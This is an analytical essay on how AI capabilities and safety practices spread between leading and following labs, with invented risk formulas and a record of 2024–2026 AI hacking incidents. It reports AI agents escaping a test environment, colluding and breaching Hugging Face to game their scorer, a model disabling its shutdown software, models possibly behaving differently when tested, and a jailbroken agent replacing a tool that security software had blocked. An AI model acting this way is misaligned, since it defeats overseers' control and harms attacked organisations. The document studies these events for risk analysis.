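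Openness might not distribute power very widely either, because if everyone has the same algorithms, computing power largely determines who can do the most with them. Bostrom expects this to favour governments and companies that are already rich. Some people may prefer that power go to them rather than to whichever laboratory happens to make a breakthrough.

He also describes a case in which openness helps a small group take over. If chips are plentiful and only one idea is missing, a tiny team could add that idea to everything others have published. Suppose one laboratory has 100 researchers and ten others have 10 each. If each laboratory has to discover everything for itself, its chance of success might rise with the square of its size, and the large laboratory would win 91% of the time. If they all publish and only the last idea matters, each laboratory's chance might be proportional to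 its size, and the large one would win half the time.

Bostrom favours partial openness, in which developers share their safety methods and goals and let outsiders supervise their plans. Publishing a method for testing an AI spreads fewer dangerous capabilities than publishing the AI itself.

### An illustrative risk curve

A simple formula shows how the two risks could balance. Let one lag of *D* months stand for both the leader's margin and the diffusion lag, and suppose that

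total risk = *m* × exp(−*D*/*a*) + *c* × (1 − exp(−*D*/*b*)).

Here *m* is the chance of a catastrophe from misuse if capabilities spread immediately, and *c* is the chance of a catastrophe from concentrated power if capabilities never spread. The misuse risk falls by 63% in the first *a* months of lag. The risk from concentrated power reaches 63% of its maximum after *b* months of lag.

The next table uses *m* = *c* = 10%, *a* = 6 and *b* = 24. These numbers are invented.

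| Lag | Misuse | Concentrated power | Total | Misuse's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 100% |
| 6 months | 3.7% | 2.2% | 5.9% | 62% |
| 11 months | 1.6% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 30% |
| 24 months | 0.2% | 6.3% | 6.5% | 3% |
| 36 months | 0.0% | 7.8% | 7.8% | Under 1% |

The total is lowest at about 11 months, where one more month of lag adds as much risk from concentrated power as it removes from misuse. In general, when *b* is greater than *a*, the best lag is

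*D* = ln(*mb*/*ca*) / (1/*a* − 1/*b*),

or zero if this is negative. The exact choice matters little in this example, since any lag from 6 to 19 months keeps the total below 6%. The shares change much more than the total does. Between 6 and 11 months, misuse goes from well over half of the risk to less than a third.

The best lag depends heavily on how dangerous misuse is. If *m* is only 2.5%, the best lag is zero, and the total risk is 2.5%. A reader who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that existing defences will mostly work should choose a low *m*, while one who agrees with Hendrycks and his co-authors should choose a high one.

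Faster defence makes society safer and reduces the need for restrictions. With *m* back at 10%, if defenders work twice as fast as in the table, so that *a* is three months, the best lag falls to seven months and the total to 3.5%. If they work half as fast as in the table, the best lag is almost 17 months and the total is 7.5%.

Takeoff speed mainly affects *b*, because a few months of exclusive access give a much larger advantage when AI is improving rapidly. With *a* still at six months, the total is 10% at every lag if *b* is also six. If *b* is only three months, an intermediate lag is the worst choice, since the total rises from 10% with no lag to a peak of 12.5% at about four months, then falls back towards 10%. With the original *b* of 24 months, the total at a four-month lag is only 6.7%. Someone who knows the lag but not how fast AI is improving could therefore badly misjudge the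 risk of concentrated power.

The formula assumes that concentrated power is harmless when there is no lag, which is too optimistic because loyal robot soldiers would be dangerous even without one. Adding a fixed risk for them would raise every total but wouldn't change the best lag. Including misalignment could change the best lag, and would favour a longer one if the leader used the extra time for safety work.

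### Access for defenders and overseers first

Using one lag for everybody overstates the trade-off. Suppose the public waits 24 months, but independent overseers get access after two. With the original numbers, misuse contributes 0.2% and concentrated power 0.8%, for a total of 1%. This assumes that overseers can prevent every abuse of power that public access would have prevented. If they can prevent only half, the total is 3.7%, which is still lower than the 5.3% achievable with a single lag.

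Forethought similarly recommends that companies share their most capable AI with several independent groups and have security that works even against their own executives. It wants governments to buy critical AI systems from more than one supplier and ensure that no one person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. It also advises against merging AI development into one central project unless that is needed to reduce other risks.

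Some overseers may need information more than access. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said that Congress and the executive branch have little visibility into frontier companies. She wants companies to disclose test results, the goals they train models to pursue, why they think their precautions are sufficient, and how much of their research AI is automating. They could give sensitive details only to the government, or to an auditor who works on their premises under a confidentiality agreement. Little of this information overlaps with the secrets a competitor would want to steal.

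Disclosure would make it harder to plan a coup with a model nobody else knew about. It would protect less well against secret loyalties, because a disloyal model could deliberately do badly on tests or give overseers misleading advice. Detecting a secret loyalty might take auditors with equally capable AI and access to the model's internals and training data.

Anthropic tried staged access when it released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It offered the model only to chosen customers, and its Project Glasswing gave selected organisations a chance to find flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

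Judging by the hacking skills of rival models released by July, defenders with early access had a head start of only a few weeks to three months before other people could use comparable models. Attackers would still have had to get past those models' safeguards.

A browser's maker can repair a flaw and update most users' computers in that time. A water company whose pumps run on unsupported software probably can't, and publishing the repair may show attackers where to look. The number of systems in use that get the repair before attackers have similar AI is therefore a better measure of success than the number of flaws that early users find.

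Narayanan and Kapoor call Project Glasswing important but insufficient. They want AI-assisted security testing to reach schools, hospitals, small businesses and government systems that lack the capacity to defend themselves, and they suggest paying professional researchers to find flaws in those systems. A company that selects only a few partners is unlikely to choose these organisations first. Selecting partners is also a form of power, because the company decides whose systems become safer first.

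Letting the government make that decision could make matters worse if officials have no clear rules. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that whether a company gets permission to release a model might depend as much on its relations with the government as on safety. It also notes that release controls miss some of the most serious future risks, which could come from models that companies use internally. Anthropic's employees, for example, had a version of Mythos Preview weeks before any customer did.

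## Do safety practices spread as fast as capabilities?

A dangerous capability is less of a threat if the followers who acquire it take the same precautions as the leader. The safety lag is the time between one developer's first use of a safety practice and its use by followers whose models are equally capable. If the leader adopts the practice as soon as its own model reaches a given level, followers have that capability without the practice for

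safety lag − capability lag

months. Suppose a laboratory releases the first model that could help a novice make a virus in January, with a filter for biological questions. A rival matches the model in July but adds a filter only the following April. The capability lag is six months and the safety lag is 15, so the rival's model has no filter for nine months. A weaker model that couldn't help the novice wouldn't need a filter, so its developer wouldn't count as late.

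### Seven practices and their dates

Chinese laboratories trail Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by much more in most safety practices than in capability. The dates for the first American laboratory to adopt each practice come from the companies' own announcements and model documentation.

| Practice | First leading US laboratory | Other US laboratories | Leading Chinese laboratories | Lag to Chinese laboratories |
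|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | Meta and xAI (draft), February 2025 | None from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai by June 2026 | Over 32 months |
| Published tests for dangerous capabilities | OpenAI, March 2023 (GPT-4) | Meta and xAI, with gaps | Z.ai, August 2026, cyber only | 41 months for cyber, longer for the rest |
| Stronger biological safeguards | Anthropic, May 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | Meta, judged inadequate in 2026 | Still weaker in GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Over 12 months |
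| Holding back a model because of its hacking skills | Anthropic, April 2026 (Mythos Preview) | Unclear | Z.ai, August 2026, for two weeks | 4 months |
| Stronger protection of weights | Anthropic, May 2025 | Unclear | Most publish their weights | Does not apply |
| Outside evaluation before release | OpenAI, March 2023 (GPT-4) | Meta, date unclear | Z.ai, August 2026 | 41 months |
| Reports on misuse | OpenAI, February 2024 | Unclear | Moonshot reviewed one case in 2026 | Unclear |

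The difference is clearest for published tests. A Chinese model first passed GPT-4 on the Epoch index in May 2024. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at Chinese releases up to mid-September 2026, 42 months after GPT-4's release, and found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Chinese developers therefore went at least 28 months after reaching GPT-4's level without publishing the kinds of tests that OpenAI published for GPT-4.

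The 3.6% in the headline is less informative. SemiAnalysis found specific safety results for 31 of 857 releases by nine companies, and only nine of those releases had results by their launch date. But according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis counted each size and version of a model separately and did not extend a flagship's results to its variants, so a company that tested one model thoroughly and released it in ten sizes would score 10%. SemiAnalysis also gave no figure for American companies and warned that a company might have run tests without publishing the results.

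Safety frameworks have spread with a similar delay. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had done so by December 2025, including firms from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from China. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had yet kept the promise. The Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, published a framework and test results in July 2025, but its framework doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

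Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 is the main exception. In August 2026, the company said it would delay publishing the model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The announcement came four months after Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, while GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, so the precaution spread faster than the capability. Z.ai's precaution was much weaker, though. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills, whereas Z.ai planned to let anyone download GLM-5.3 once vetted security partners had tested it.

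### Is this a Chinese problem?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the most recent broad comparison, suggests that the main divide is between the three leaders and everyone else. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind averaged 2.3, Meta and xAI averaged 1.0, and Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek averaged 0.7. The French company Mistral came last with 0.3. xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba, even though it has published a framework and they haven't.

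Followers do not seem to be catching up on this measure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already found a clear divide between the same three leaders and the rest. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta had improved its overall grade by the summer, while the grades of OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek had fallen. Small changes may mean little, because the institute added a reviewer and two indicators between the editions.

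Companies also score lower on the index if they don't disclose their safety practices, so a company with good private practices could score badly. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey. A company could also score too well if it describes precautions that it doesn't carry out.

### Promises and tests

The Future of Life Institute assumes that companies' official reports are truthful, because it can't check them. It doesn't try to grade how well companies protect their weights, since they rarely disclose enough. Its reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. No company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model to measure whether people with access to the model do better at dangerous tasks than people without it. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.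 So even at the leading laboratories, some of the practices in the table are partly promises.

In September 2025, government testers at CAISI tested several models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

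The results for GLM-5.2 nine months later were mixed. CAISI found that it refused most of 30 overtly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software but stated no malicious purpose, it never refused in up to 300 messages. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. Z.ai had published no results of its own for safeguards, security or cyber skills.

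GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on it, and it withstood new attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the American models. DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, are different companies, so these results don't prove that Chinese safeguards improved in general.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build attacks or break into a simulated network. Moonshot published the weights anyway, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports.

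CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any extra filters that Z.ai may use, but tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers face. This is still the right comparison for misuse, because an attacker can also run GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's filters. CAISI notes that an attacker could also remove the model's refusals entirely, so the test results probably understate how easy misuse is.

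Some Chinese testers have reached similar conclusions, which makes bias a less likely explanation for the American results. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based safety organisation, reports that a major Chinese state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse.

### Why some practices spread and others don't

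Followers quickly copy safety methods that also improve their products. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly as safety research. People compare a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer. The method made chatbots far more useful, and nearly every developer now uses it or something similar. Resistance to hijacking also improves a product, because no business wants an agent that gives passwords to anyone who emails it. This may be why GLM-5.2 did best on that test.

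Other precautions cost the developer money and mainly benefit people outside the company. Testing whether a model helps novices with biology takes experts, volunteers and months of work, but paying customers gain almost nothing from it. If a trial cost $5 million, it would have taken almost 5% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million, but a far smaller share of OpenAI's. Publishing the results might also hurt a Chinese company, because US officials could use evidence of a dangerous capability to argue for more restrictions.

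According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, and several people at China's main AI conference argued that American chip restrictions leave less computing power for testing. The restrictions may limit large evaluations, but they don't explain why so few companies publish results, since publishing takes hardly any computing power.

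Distillation can widen the gap because it copies skills more reliably than refusals. A developer copying the coding skills of a leader's model has no reason to ask that model how to make a virus, and if it did, it would probably discard the refusals as useless training data. Distillation also doesn't copy the leader's filters, which block dangerous requests and answers but aren't part of the model. A distilled model may still learn some refusals by accident.

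Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor the model's use and check its users. UK AISI notes that the developer also can no longer improve the model's safeguards as weaknesses emerge. According to *Red Lines* (2026), at least seven Chinese developers publish the weights of highly capable models. These developers will not catch up on monitoring and user checks unless they stop publishing their best models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that safety practices differ greatly between developers of open-weight models, which have no commonly adopted standards. All of them can still test models before release and leave dangerous material out of the training data.

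### Signs of catching up

The strongest evidence against a permanent safety lag comes from recent Chinese models. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026 and found it safer than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones involving blackmail and dangerous tools. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that, when warned of a shutdown, the model disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. The rate was 2% when it was also explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

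Fangcun said that it received no money or special access from DeepSeek, and that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it might behave worse in normal use. *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, an article in the state-run Global Times, says the model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. If independent testers confirm this, DeepSeek will have improved greatly in a little over a year. Fangcun also argues that open weights make outside scrutiny easier, which is an advantage over closed models.

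Chinese companies have also made more commitments. An industry alliance organised a set in December 2024, and members of a new national network, the China AI Safety and Development Association, renewed and slightly expanded them in 2025. DeepSeek did not join the second round. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call the network's creation a pivotal moment. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that 13 companies have signed separate commitments on AI agents. These are all promises, but some companies have also made concrete changes. In October 2026, ByteDance set up a safety department and Moonshot acted to curb the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, an index of its briefings.

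Followers can learn from other people's problems before they have their own. After warnings about security risks in OpenClaw, a widely used agent program, China's cyber emergency centre wrote guidance for users, companies and cloud providers, and a standards body drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the program safely. Leaders also publish methods that anyone can follow. Since April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum has released reports on testing for dangerous capabilities, third-party assessment and managing cyber risks.

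The gap can also close because leaders do less. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. A follower that never made such a pledge is now closer to the leaders without doing anything. In other respects, the leaders have moved further ahead. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report that discussed an unreleased model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

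### What laws can impose

A law can require precautions that a company has no commercial reason to take. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. It applies to any provider that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the provider is based. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

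Thresholds in safety laws leave out many followers. California's requirement to publish a framework covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and earned over $500 million in the previous year. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, and its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continues, its revenue will pass $500 million in 2028, and the requirement could apply from 2029. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent already earn far more than $500 million, so whether the requirement covers them depends mainly on the computing threshold.

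That threshold works less well against followers than against leaders because training keeps getting more efficient. If better algorithms cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, a follower could match a model trained at California's threshold a year later with a third of the computation. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in its strictest category, but Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used only 4 × 10²⁴. European regulators can add smaller models to the category, but this helps only if they notice them early enough. A law based on tested capability would avoid this problem, but regulators would have to test many more models.

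Enforcement is harder still, because a regulator can fine a company with offices and customers in its territory, but a Chinese company that only puts weights on a public website has less to lose. In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic, an American company, to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release. It can't do the same to a Chinese model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The United States also still relies on companies' cooperation for testing before release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the cyber evaluation process under a June 2026 executive order as voluntary and incomplete.

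China could impose safety practices on its laboratories more easily than anyone else could. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* notes that many Chinese safeguards come from the government and don't depend on companies volunteering. But so far the binding rules mostly concern applications and their effects on users. For example, Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a complete ban on offering virtual partners to children.

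The latest version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, warns of models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or gain access to resources without permission. SemiAnalysis notes that the framework imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capability. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that Beijing did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Chinese companies largely defer to government guidance on safety, so the safety lag could shrink quickly if officials changed their minds.

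### The effect on risk shares

Followers' models pose more risk when safety practices take longer to spread than capabilities do. The first example below uses World A's invented probabilities, with a total risk of 10%. It assumes that followers' models account for 1.5 of the 2 percentage points from misuse and 0.5 of the 1 point from accidents. They account for only 1 of the 6 points from misalignment because they are still well behind the frontier. If missing precautions double each of these contributions, the total rises to 13%. The last column instead assumes that followers are almost level with the leader and account for 4 of the 6 points from misalignment.

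| Source | Precautions spread with capability | Precautions late, followers well behind | Precautions late, followers almost level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 6% (share 60%) | 7% (share 54%) | 10% (share 63%) |
| Misuse | 2% (share 20%) | 3.5% (share 27%) | 3.5% (share 22%) |
| Accident | 1% (share 10%) | 1.5% (share 12%) | 1.5% (share 9%) |
| Structural | 1% (share 10%) | 1% (share 8%) | 1% (share 6%) |
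| Total | 10% | 13% | 16% |

Late precautions increase misuse's share of the risk whether followers are close to the leader or far behind. They also increase misalignment's share when followers are close, but reduce it when followers are far behind. Forecasters who agree about the safety lag could therefore reach opposite conclusions about its effect on misalignment's share if they disagree about the leader's margin.

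Open weights limit how much misuse can be reduced by spreading safety practices faster. If Chinese developers adopted American-style refusals, these would stop careless or unskilled users, but a capable attacker could still remove them from a downloaded model. Withholding the weights or preparing defences is more useful against such attackers.

Most people who run a downloaded model want it to work properly and have no reason to remove its safeguards against accidents and misalignment. Better training and testing by followers could therefore reduce those risks even for open models. But progress on misalignment may be slower. In May 2026, Concordia AI tested models from leading developers and found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

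## What did the 2024–2026 record show about risk sources?

No AI catastrophes are on record to test forecasts of risk shares against, but smaller harms now are, and most of them involve hacking. The 2024–2026 period suits a rough test because the speed of progress changed more than the lag between the best models and open-weight ones. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The pace has stayed near 15 points a year since, while open-weight models have remained roughly half a year behind.

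### What each view predicts

If speed is the better predictor, misalignment and accidents should have made up a larger share of harms soon after April 2024, when progress sped up, because developers who release better models more quickly have less time to understand each one. The mix of harms should then have stabilized when the pace did.

If the lag is the better predictor, we would expect misuse to follow each capability as it spreads. Hackers would start using a new capability when a company sells access to it, and would be able to use downloadable models for the same job about half a year later. Failures of control would happen mainly at the leading laboratories, because only they have the newest models.

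A third possible explanation is that AI agents started hacking simply because models became good enough at it, and would have done so regardless of the speed of progress or the length of the lag.

| Incident | Date | Risk source | The model's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying on about 30 organisations | September 2025 | Misuse | Closed model on general sale |
| Criminals develop an attack on an unknown flaw | By May 2026 | Misuse | Unclear |
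| Agent tries to exploit a flaw in Langflow | May 2026 | Misuse | Open-weight, behind the frontier |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 2026 | Misalignment, partly accident | Mostly an unreleased model at the frontier |
| Anthropic and Meta models hack real systems in tests | Disclosed in summer 2026 | Misalignment or accident | Leading laboratories' models, before release |
| Break-ins at about 100 companies | September–October 2026 | Misuse | Open-weight and closed models together |
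| Attack on a European telecoms company | Autumn 2026 | Misuse | Open-weight, behind the frontier |
| Automated attack on French websites | By November 2026 | Misuse | Frontier and locally hosted models |
| Chinese military and police research | 2024–2026 | Structural or misuse | Small distilled models |

### Misuse of closed and open models

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. The hackers used a product that Anthropic sold, so serious misuse did not require open weights.

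By the following spring, an attacker was using a model from an open-weight developer for simpler work. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered a session from 7 May 2026 in which an agent running on DeepSeek found a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. The agent downloaded a publicly available exploit and tried to use it, apparently without instructions beyond the initial task. The session came almost eight months after the Claude campaign, roughly matching the measured lag, but trying a public exploit is much easier than running an espionage campaign.

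A closer equivalent came in the autumn. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an agent running on DeepSeek Flash that spent more than two weeks attacking a telecoms company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. The operator mostly checked in with short messages such as "Go on". When security software blocked one of the agent's tools, the agent wrote a replacement. The agent also claimed to have reached millions of patient records, but Malbear Labs, which discovered the operation, did not say whether it had checked this with the victims. If this is the right comparison, open models took more than a year to follow Claude, much longer than the measured lag.

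Attackers also combine open and closed models. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a campaign that began on 25 September 2026, in which one hacker's agents tried to break into over 1,200 websites and succeeded at about 100 companies. The hacker spent about $5,000 on DeepSeek and Claude Code, or about $50 per successful breach.

The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described hackers using AI in late 2025 to speed up target research, deception and malware development. In May, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working exploit for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals planned a mass attack but that their own mistakes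 probably prevented it.

By November, Google believed it had found the first cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that the attackers' system compares widely used software before and after a security update, infers which flaw the update fixed, then writes an exploit and launches it. The system uses both frontier models and models that the attackers can host themselves. Epoch AI had shown in October that an open model could do much of this work. In its tests, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

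Google also counted the zero-days that attackers exploited, which averaged eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month earlier in 2026 but reached 22 in August. If attackers exploited new flaws independently at a steady rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 37 years. The jump came soon after several models that could complete long simulated attacks went on sale, as the lag view would predict. However, the count does not show how many of these attacks used AI, and one group with several exploits could account for much of the increase.

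### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

The clearest failure of control involved a model that OpenAI had never released. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws, agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

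Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but they expected the automated scorer to check their methods. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, so it counts as misalignment.

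OpenAI traces the behaviour to a combination of causes. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Training had also sometimes rewarded cheating. For example, one agent earned full credit by copying a hidden program it was supposed to recreate. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and agents that worked longer were more likely to look for a way out.

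OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In later experiments, the instructions and software from its products reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. Faulty tasks and weak isolation are engineering mistakes, so part of this incident could also count as an accident.

Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that both companies said their models had hacked real systems in tests before release. Anthropic said its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. These breaches were accidents if the models took the real targets for part of the exercise, but misalignment if they knew the targets were real and outside it.

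### Was competitive haste a cause?

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state has not yet proved this allegation. If it does, competitive pressure would be a structural cause of the best-known misalignment incident.

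The known timeline is consistent with haste. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents passing messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert, traced it to the hacking tests and decided the tests didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software store. OpenAI made some repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and within a week the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

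Staff might have restarted the tests so soon because they were in a hurry or because they thought they had fixed the problem. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for its response did not yet understand the significance of the communication between agents. In the Uber crash, by contrast, investigators learned why engineers had switched off the emergency brake.

METR's investigation could not settle the matter because, under its agreement with OpenAI, it did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the safeguards were adequate. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether a company's planned fixes would work. Even an investigation of that kind might not reveal haste, because that would require evidence of why managers allowed the tests to continue.

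OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge, as quoted in KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). An industry-wide problem could equally come from shared competitive pressure or shared training methods.

### Distilled models in China's army and police

Cases of distilled models in military and police work are harder to classify. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026. Members of one military unit used outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models to summarise computer code, and found no significant loss of accuracy. Engineers at a state-owned electronics group distilled large security models to run inside street cameras that can identify faces in crowds at night.

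Most of these papers describe experiments or proposals, so they are weak evidence of what the army and police use. They also lag behind current practice, because Chinese journals often take a year or two to publish papers. Cheung concludes that distilling Western models plays an important but not decisive role in Chinese AI.

OpenAI prohibits national-security uses that it hasn't approved, so the military unit's work probably counts as misuse. It is also a structural risk because it is part of an arms race. The cameras are a clearer example of concentrated power because they help a government watch its own citizens. They also complicate the argument that fast diffusion keeps power dispersed. A small model that runs on cheap hardware can help someone resist a government, but the government can also use it to put a capable camera on every street.

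### How far does the record favour the lag?

The simple version of the speed view fits the record poorly. The Claude espionage campaign took place 17 months after progress sped up. Misuse then went from AI that helped hackers to AI that ran whole attacks within about a year, while the index kept rising at about the same pace.

A defender of that view could instead point to METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025, since most of the incidents came after that date. But a matching acceleration is easy to find once the dates of the incidents are known. The pace of progress in 2024–2026 is also a poor proxy for takeoff speed, because people still did most AI research then.

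The lag view is mostly right about the order of events. Hackers used a commercial closed model before the known cases with DeepSeek, and the known failures of control involved the leading laboratories' own models. The view is less accurate about the timing, since open models took either eight months or over a year to follow, depending on which attacks one compares.

The lag in practical hacking skill may also have been much shorter than half a year. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested models on ten hacking scenarios based on flaws that were not public. GLM-5.1 outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, which was only two months older, although Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better than both. This was one small private test, but if it is right, the timing of attackers' adoption of open models may have depended more on habits and prices than on the models'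 abilities.

The biggest weakness of the test is that neither the lag nor the leader's margin changed much, so the record can't show what a larger change would have done. It can show that misuse followed access, but not that a two-year lag would have prevented it. The third explanation, that models simply became good enough, fits most of the same events, because the leading models acquired the necessary skills first and the open ones later.

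The record should therefore change a forecaster's mind only slightly. Suppose these events were 60% likely if the lag view is right and 40% likely if the speed view is right. Someone who had thought the two views equally plausible should now assign the lag view a probability of 60%. The 60% and 40% likelihoods are invented, but a much larger gap between them would be hard to justify.

### What the record leaves out

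A list of known incidents depends heavily on who reports them. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to KPBS, that is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The table has nine entries, of which six are cases of misuse and three are test failures, one for each of three companies. Counting each of OpenAI's 80 cases separately would raise the test failures' share from a third to over 90%. Counting victims would lower it, because a single misuse campaign breached about 100 companies.

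The leading American laboratories also disclose more than most of their followers, so the lack of similar reports from Chinese laboratories is only weak evidence that Chinese agents stay under control. In outside tests, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash sometimes disabled the software meant to shut it down, which shows that such tendencies are not limited to the leaders' models.

The record probably misses even more misuse of open models. Anthropic noticed the 2025 campaign among its own customers, but no developer can monitor a model that an attacker runs privately. Malbear found the telecoms attack only because the attacker had left the working files in an unprotected directory. It is still unclear whether the attacker had downloaded the model or was using an online service. The attacker wrote a jailbreak prompt of about 78,000 characters, which would have been less useful for a downloaded model with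 its refusals removed.

Suppose companies catch half of the campaigns that use their closed models, and investigators find one in 20 of those that run on attackers' own machines. Two known campaigns of each kind would imply a total of four that used closed models and 40 that ran on attackers' own machines.

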